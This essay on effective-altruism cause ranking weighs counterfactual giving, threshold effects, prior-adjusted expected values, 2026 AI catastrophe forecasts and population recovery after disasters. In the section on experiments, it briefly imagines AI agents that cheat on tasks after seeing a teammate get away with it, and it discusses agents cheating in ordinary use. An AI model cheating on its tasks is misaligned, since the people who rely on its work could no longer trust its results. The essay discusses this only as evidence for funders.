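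The same reasoning applies to people who advise donors. Persuading a foundation to move $1 million from a project that does 8 units of good per dollar to one that does 10 gains 2 million units. Persuading a donor to move $1 million from something useless to a project that does 2 units per dollar gains as much, though that project is far less cost-effective. An evaluator achieves less than the total it directs would suggest if its readers would have given to good charities anyway. But donors who have never cared about cost-effectiveness are probably much harder to persuade, so it isn't obvious where an adviser's time is best spent.

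### Benefits that come in steps

These calculations all assume that a little more money does a little more good. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue that this is roughly true of bed nets but false of many attempts to change a society. They criticise what they call "myopic marginalism", the habit of using the return on past donations to predict the return on the next one.

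Their main examples are harmful customs that people follow because everyone else does. Families in China bound their daughters' feet partly because a girl with unbound feet would struggle to marry, so a family that stopped alone made its daughter worse off. Once enough families had stopped, the others had little reason to continue, and a practice that had lasted a thousand years ended within a generation. An evaluator who measured a campaign's results just before that point would have found almost no benefit, or even some harm, and advised donors to give elsewhere.

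In principle, one can deal with this by looking at what groups of contributors achieve together. The Shapley value, a tool from game theory, credits each contributor with what they add when they join the group, averaged over every order in which the group could have formed. If it takes two people to lift a rock, each gets half the credit. But this calculation requires knowing how many people are needed, and nobody knows in advance how many families must abandon a custom before the rest follow.

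Côté and Steuwer conclude that donors may reasonably support either kind of charity. Someone who dislikes acting on poor information can choose bed nets. But a rational donor need not share that attitude, and if every effective altruist always plays it safe, liberty and justice will keep losing out to health and income. Côté and Steuwer still think the movement is right to criticise gifts to wealthy universities.

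Steps alone don't defeat expected-value reasoning, though. Suppose a campaign will do 100 million units of good once its funding passes some threshold, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and $10 million. Each dollar in that range has a one in ten million chance of being decisive, so its expected value is 10 units, the same as the charity's in the earlier example. The difficulty is that someone had to make up the range and the odds, and Côté and Steuwer are right that past cases offer little help in estimating them.

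In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi questions a related assumption, that each extra dollar spent on a problem does less good than the one before. Effective altruists rely on this assumption when they favour neglected causes and tell donors to fund the cheapest opportunities first. Broi asks what they would do if some project became worthwhile only with a great deal of money.

He imagines two donors, Alice and Bob. If both fund ordinary projects, they do 1 unit of good between them. If both fund the big project, they do 2. If only one of them funds the big project, it fails, and the other's ordinary project does 0.6. Donors who always take the easiest opportunity first will do 1 unit of good, and may never notice that they could have done 2. To do better, they would need to save up or coordinate.

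Broi doesn't claim that any such project is available, and he concedes that expected returns may still diminish when nobody knows where the threshold lies. For example, a well-funded election campaign either wins or loses, but an extra donation probably improves its chances only slightly.

If Broi's big projects exist, they weaken Gabriel's argument in one respect. A foundation can pay for things that thousands of scattered donors can't, so freeing its money might be more useful than buying a few more nets. But freeing the money helps only if the foundation was short of funds for the project, and Gabriel argued that the large donors of 2015 had enough money already.

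### Wanting to be the one who helps

Some donors will find Gabriel's argument discouraging even if the freed money does almost as much good. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to be suspicious of that reaction by distinguishing wanting the world to be better from wanting to be the person who makes it better. MacAskill had himself described effective altruism in 2015 as trying to make the most difference you can.

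In one example, Jacinta and Abdullah both see a child drowning in a pond, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would do a better job, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to do good herself. In another, Jon hopes that a landslide is severe because he could then save six people instead of two, although fourteen others would die instead of one. A donor who hopes that no foundation will pay for bed nets, so that their own gift will count, makes a mistake much like Jon's.

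The conflict can also affect what people do when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose two donors each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does some small harm. Each risky project saves either four lives or none, and the two are linked so that exactly one will succeed. A donor who badly wants to be sure of making a difference will choose the safe project. If both donors do so, they save four lives and cause two small harms, whereas if both had taken the risk, they would have saved four lives for certain and caused no harm.

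Greaves and colleagues object only to some ways of thinking about one's own difference. Someone who simply maximises the expected difference they make, counting all the consequences, avoids this problem. So Gabriel's question about what would have happened otherwise is still the right one for deciding where to give. A donor who learns that a foundation will pay for the nets anyway should be pleased about the nets, then check whether their own money would do more good on something the foundation won't fund.

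## What do the objections imply for ranking AI risk among causes?

Effective altruists recommend bed nets on the basis of randomized controlled trials, but they also fund AI safety, the effort to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. No trial can test whether a research grant prevents a catastrophe that may never happen, so effective altruists would not fund this work if they trusted only firm evidence.

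Gabriel's 2017 paper doesn't address this puzzle, but he returned to extinction risk with Brian McElwee in *Effective altruism, global poverty, and systemic change* (2019). They sort projects by how much good they might do and how confident a donor can be of the result. They call the movement's favourite poverty programmes "low-value/high-confidence" and its efforts against extinction "high-value/low-confidence". Attempts to reduce poverty through large-scale systemic change fall in between, as "medium-value/medium-confidence". Gabriel and McElwee think it quite likely that some of these attempts are better bets than the movement's favourite poverty programmes.

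Some invented figures show why this pattern is odd.

| Project | Chance of success | Good done if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| Campaign to reform an institution | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| Research on extinction risk | 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 |

A donor who wants confidence will choose the nets, and one who maximises expected value will choose the research. Neither aim explains why someone would fund both but skip the campaign. Gabriel and McElwee conclude that effective altruists are not simply biased towards confidence, and attribute this pattern to an "understandable yet still misguided" preference for political neutrality.

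That may be right about poverty, but the campaign might also go unfunded because the movement's donors want different things. If GiveWell's readers want confidence and the funders of AI research want high expected value, the campaign gets nothing even if nobody objects to politics. Open Philanthropy also funded criminal justice reform in the United States, which is not a politically neutral cause.

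### Karnofsky's change of mind

Holden Karnofsky, who founded GiveWell with Hassenfeld and later led Open Philanthropy, first declined to support AI safety work and then made it a priority. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) describe this reversal in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*. They combined three studies, on tropical diseases, lab-grown meat and transhumanism (the project of changing the human condition through technology). The transhumanism study included 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism, held in the San Francisco Bay Area and England between 2016 and 2021. The team added 15 interviews on AI safety. Such interviews can show how people justify their choices, but not how common each view is.

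In 2011, Karnofsky explained why he would not recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superhuman AI. He agreed with many of its most controversial views, including that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But he knew little about AI research, so he looked to people who should know more, and few of them endorsed the institute. He also reasoned that if its staff had rare insights, they should have been able to turn them into impressive achievements or affiliations.

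Open Philanthropy changed its position on both MIRI and AI safety in 2015, after what it called a "shallow investigation", in which its staff talked informally to scientists and investors already known for publicly warning about global catastrophes. In 2016, Karnofsky credited an open letter from the Future of Life Institute and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with changing his mind. He now thought that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

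The lack of expert endorsement was therefore a reason to refuse in 2011 but counted for much less by 2016. Giving it less weight was fair if there really were no experts. But people who have already warned of a danger are unlikely to say it isn't real, so the investigation was a weak test of whether it was.

This suggests a different complaint from the one Gabriel made in 2017. He worried that evaluators held every project to a standard that few could meet. Here, funders relaxed the standard for AI because the usual evidence did not exist, though many political campaigns lack it too. They may have had good reasons to treat the two differently, since the possible harm from AI is so much larger, but that justification rests mostly on an estimate of how large the harm could be.

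Some of the people Taillandier and colleagues interviewed were uneasy about this. One said that very large expected values were "kind of like magic numbers". A computer science student had at first rejected the arguments for AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He accepted them after thinking more about population ethics, which concerns the moral value of future people. So a higher estimate of the stakes persuaded him, and he could have reached it without learning anything new about AI.

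### Shrinking large estimates

Karnofsky had himself given a reason to distrust such numbers, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He had met many people who argued that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best ones, because "any imaginable probability of success" would put them ahead.

His reply starts from an everyday case. One restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and another has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second, because three reviews say little and most restaurants are not perfect. In the same way, a donor should combine an estimate of a project's value with a prior, which is what the donor would expect of such projects before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the adjusted value is:

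adjusted value = (m ÷ s² + x ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, x is the estimate, and e is the standard deviation of its error. The rougher the estimate, the less weight it gets. If the prior has a mean and standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 5 with an error of 1 becomes 3, halfway between the prior mean and the estimate. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 becomes about 1.001, so the donor should almost ignore it.

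Multiplying a rough estimate by a small probability does not have the same effect. A donor who gives the estimate of 1,000 a 10% chance of being right would still value the project at 100. If researchers found better evidence and cut the estimate's error from 1,000 to 10, the adjusted value would rise to about 11.

Karnofsky doubted that explicit calculations with guessed inputs were a good way to maximize expected value, though he did not attack the goal itself. He said he would rather state an intuition openly.

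Toby Ord, replying under the essay, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates but objected to the bell curve in extreme cases. A normal prior makes a project 1,000 times better than average practically impossible, so the formula treats any such claim as an error. With a heavier-tailed prior, one that makes extreme values less rare, large estimates shrink less. Karnofsky answered that he still found normal or log-normal priors reasonable for extinction risk, and that most of his argument did not depend on them. (A log-normal prior is a bell curve over orders of magnitude.)

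Dickens (2016), in *On Priors*, calculated how much the choice of prior matters. He set the value of a donation to GiveDirectly at 1. His unadjusted estimates were 11 for the Against Malaria Foundation and 10⁴⁰ for work on existential risk, the latter taken from his own earlier calculations. He assumed that the malaria estimate was typically wrong by a factor of 2 and the existential risk estimate by a factor of 100. He then tried log-normal priors and Pareto priors, which have heavier tails.

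| Prior | Malaria, adjusted | Existential risk, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, narrow | 5.8 | 225 |
| Log-normal, wider | 9.0 | 100 million |
| Pareto, lighter tail | 6.8 | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Pareto, heavier tail | 9.4 | 3 × 10³⁴ |

Changing the prior barely affects the malaria estimate but changes the existential risk estimate by a factor of more than 10³². Dickens preferred the narrow log-normal prior, partly because he could not believe that $1 for AI safety was worth $94 quadrillion for GiveDirectly. He admitted that this "isn't great reasoning". If someone chooses a prior because it gives acceptable answers, those answers don't independently support a ranking.

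The result also depends on the assumed error, and a factor of 100 seems far too small for an estimate of 10⁴⁰. If the typical error were ten orders of magnitude, the narrow log-normal prior would reduce the figure to about 1.3, and malaria would rank higher.

Carl Shulman suggested in a comment that donors should spread their belief over several priors and update the weights as evidence comes in. That is sensible, but it doesn't remove the problem. If a donor gives the lighter-tailed Pareto prior a weight of 10% and averages the adjusted values, existential risk still scores about 10¹⁶. A small chance that that Pareto prior is right determines the ranking, much as a small chance of success did in the argument Karnofsky was resisting.

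Karnofsky's argument is therefore a good reason not to rank AI risk above malaria just because a rough calculation gives a bigger number. The formula can't show that AI risk belongs below malaria either, because its result depends on assumptions that nobody can check.

### How far the inputs vary

However, the case for AI safety need not rely on a tiny probability. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the people alive within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). In September, the institute put a similar question to four leading AI models (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The table gives the median answers.

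| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Some people who build AI are more worried. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who thinks AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. The Forecasting Research Institute cites a figure of 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within a few decades. Amodei worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's 2011 essay. In the comments on that essay, he called most of the extreme threats then under discussion poorly understood and relatively far off, and doubted that he would ever have to choose in practice between an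 existential risk charity and a poverty charity.

Harford mocks the habit of making up a number and calling it "P(doom)". The forecasts do deserve caution. An AI model matched the best human forecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026, but Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how well this success carries over to less traditional questions. Nor can anyone score a forecast about 2050 today.

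Still, these disagreements are small compared with those in Dickens's table. Moving from the experts' 2% to the AI models' 6% triples the value of preventing a catastrophe by 2050, whereas changing the prior can multiply an estimate by trillions. The experts' figure is alarming even if we ignore future generations. A catastrophe of this size would kill at least 800 million people, so a 2% chance means at least 16 million expected deaths.

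The much larger estimates come from counting everyone who would never be born after an extinction. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question whether this makes preventing extinction better than preventing smaller disasters. They accept that future lives matter as much as present ones, but dispute the assumption that the population would recover from anything short of extinction.

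In a summary of the published version, a 2025 book chapter, Alexandrie explains the chapter's test, which divides the percentage of future lives lost by the percentage of current lives lost. Extinction means losing 100% of both, so its ratio is 1. If a disaster kills 10% of people but the population later recovers enough that only 2% of future lives are lost, the ratio is 0.2, and preventing extinction is more cost-effective. If the population stays 10% smaller forever, the ratio is 1, and preventing either is equally cost-effective.

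Whether the population recovers depends on the economic model. If social norms determine how many children people have, survivors will have families of the usual size and the lost tenth of the population will never be replaced. In a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, survivors have more land each and their numbers grow back. In the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh children against other uses of their time. A disaster that makes labour scarce raises wages, so parents give up more income for the time they spend on children, and the population could shrink further.

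A disaster that destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion prevents recovery in all three models. Suppose a war kills half of humanity and destroys half of everything else. Each survivor has as much land and machinery as before, so wages stay the same and people have no economic reason to have larger families.

Alexandrie and Eden's ratio measures cost-effectiveness only if governments already divide their money so that the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same number of current lives. That is doubtful for AI, because it is a new risk and governments have had little time to settle their spending on it. Alexandrie and Eden's result means that a cause can't rank first simply because it might end humanity, and it strengthens the case for work on pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't lower AI's rank, since AI could also cause disasters short of extinction.

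The chapter also shows how easily such numbers become implausibly large. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000. In one of the models, the population stays permanently larger if the donor also adds $40,000 of capital, so that the extra person doesn't lower anyone's wages. Assuming 10²⁴ future lives, every $100 creates about 275 billion lives, over 1,000 times an estimate Greaves and MacAskill published for preventing engineered pandemics. Alexandrie and Eden don't recommend the scheme, and cite Karnofsky's warning against taking such estimates literally.

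### What experiments on AI models can settle

When Karnofsky changed his mind, the case for AI safety was mostly theoretical. Researchers can now run experiments on working AI systems. For example, they could randomly choose some AI agents to see a teammate cheat on a task and get away with it, and might find that those agents then cheat far more often than the others.

Such an experimental result would be good evidence about how models behave, but much weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is or how much a grant would change that likelihood. A donor also needs to know those two things to rank AI risk among causes.

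This evidence of misbehaviour should have some effect on estimates of the danger. Anyone who had assumed that a group of AI agents would keep its members honest has reason to worry more. But many things would have to happen between AI agents cheating on a task and AI killing 800 million people, and people may prevent one of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, against 2% for a global catastrophe. Some expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protections in time. If they are right, clear evidence of misbehaviour could lower the risk by prompting people to act.

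Experiments on models are even less informative about what a grant achieves. If a foundation spends $10 million on safety research and reduces a 2% risk of catastrophe by one part in ten thousand, to 1.9998%, it saves 1,600 lives in expectation, at about $6,250 each. That is close to the price of saving a life with bed nets. If the same grant reduces the risk by one part in a million, each life costs $625,000. Nobody can measure a change of either size, yet the difference between them affects the cost per life far more than whether the risk is 2% or 6%.

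The counterfactual problem applies here too, because AI companies have commercial reasons to stop their agents cheating and might pay for the same research themselves. A grant could also do harm if the research happened to speed up AI progress, since the experts thought a catastrophe by 2050 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Open Philanthropy gave money to OpenAI when it was still a non-profit. Judging that grant requires knowing how OpenAI and its rivals would have developed without it, which cannot be learned by testing a model's behaviour.

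### What AI safety funders look for

In the years that Taillandier and colleagues describe, Open Philanthropy relied heavily on judgement. Its staff thought that neither expert surveys nor extrapolations from current progress could reliably predict breakthroughs in AI. Karnofsky called the approach "hits-based", meaning that a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few great successes. Quantification bias was not much of a risk in this work, because there was so little to quantify.

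That is less true now. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that November) requested proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety research. Most of the areas involved experiments on language models, but the list also included theoretical work and new ideas for controlling superhuman AI.

This tilt towards what researchers can measure may not be a bias. It would also appear if measurable projects were the best ones, and the same is true of GiveWell's preference for treating tropical diseases. Experiments on current models can expose real faults and test theorists' ideas. But a funder who can count published results may come to prefer work that produces them quickly. The models that people fear most do not exist yet, and findings about today's models may not apply to them.

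A funder could guard against this by judging grants on their effects as well as their findings. After funding an experiment on cheating, for example, it could ask whether any AI company changed how its agents work together, whether cheating then fell in ordinary use, and whether the company would have made the change anyway. The funder still would not know how much the risk of catastrophe had fallen, but it would have better evidence than a count of papers.

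Gabriel and McElwee's worry about neutrality may also apply within AI safety. A passage from the 2019 book, quoted in the forum post *Systemic change*, urges the movement to "recalibrate its preference for technological solutions to global poverty over political solutions". Technical AI research could appeal to donors as bed nets do, because it rarely requires them to take a political side.

Yet governments may affect the risk as much as researchers do. The experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, although both were already on the market. A campaign to improve such rules would be as hard to evaluate as the campaigns Gabriel had in mind, and a funder used to clean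 experiments could easily overlook it.
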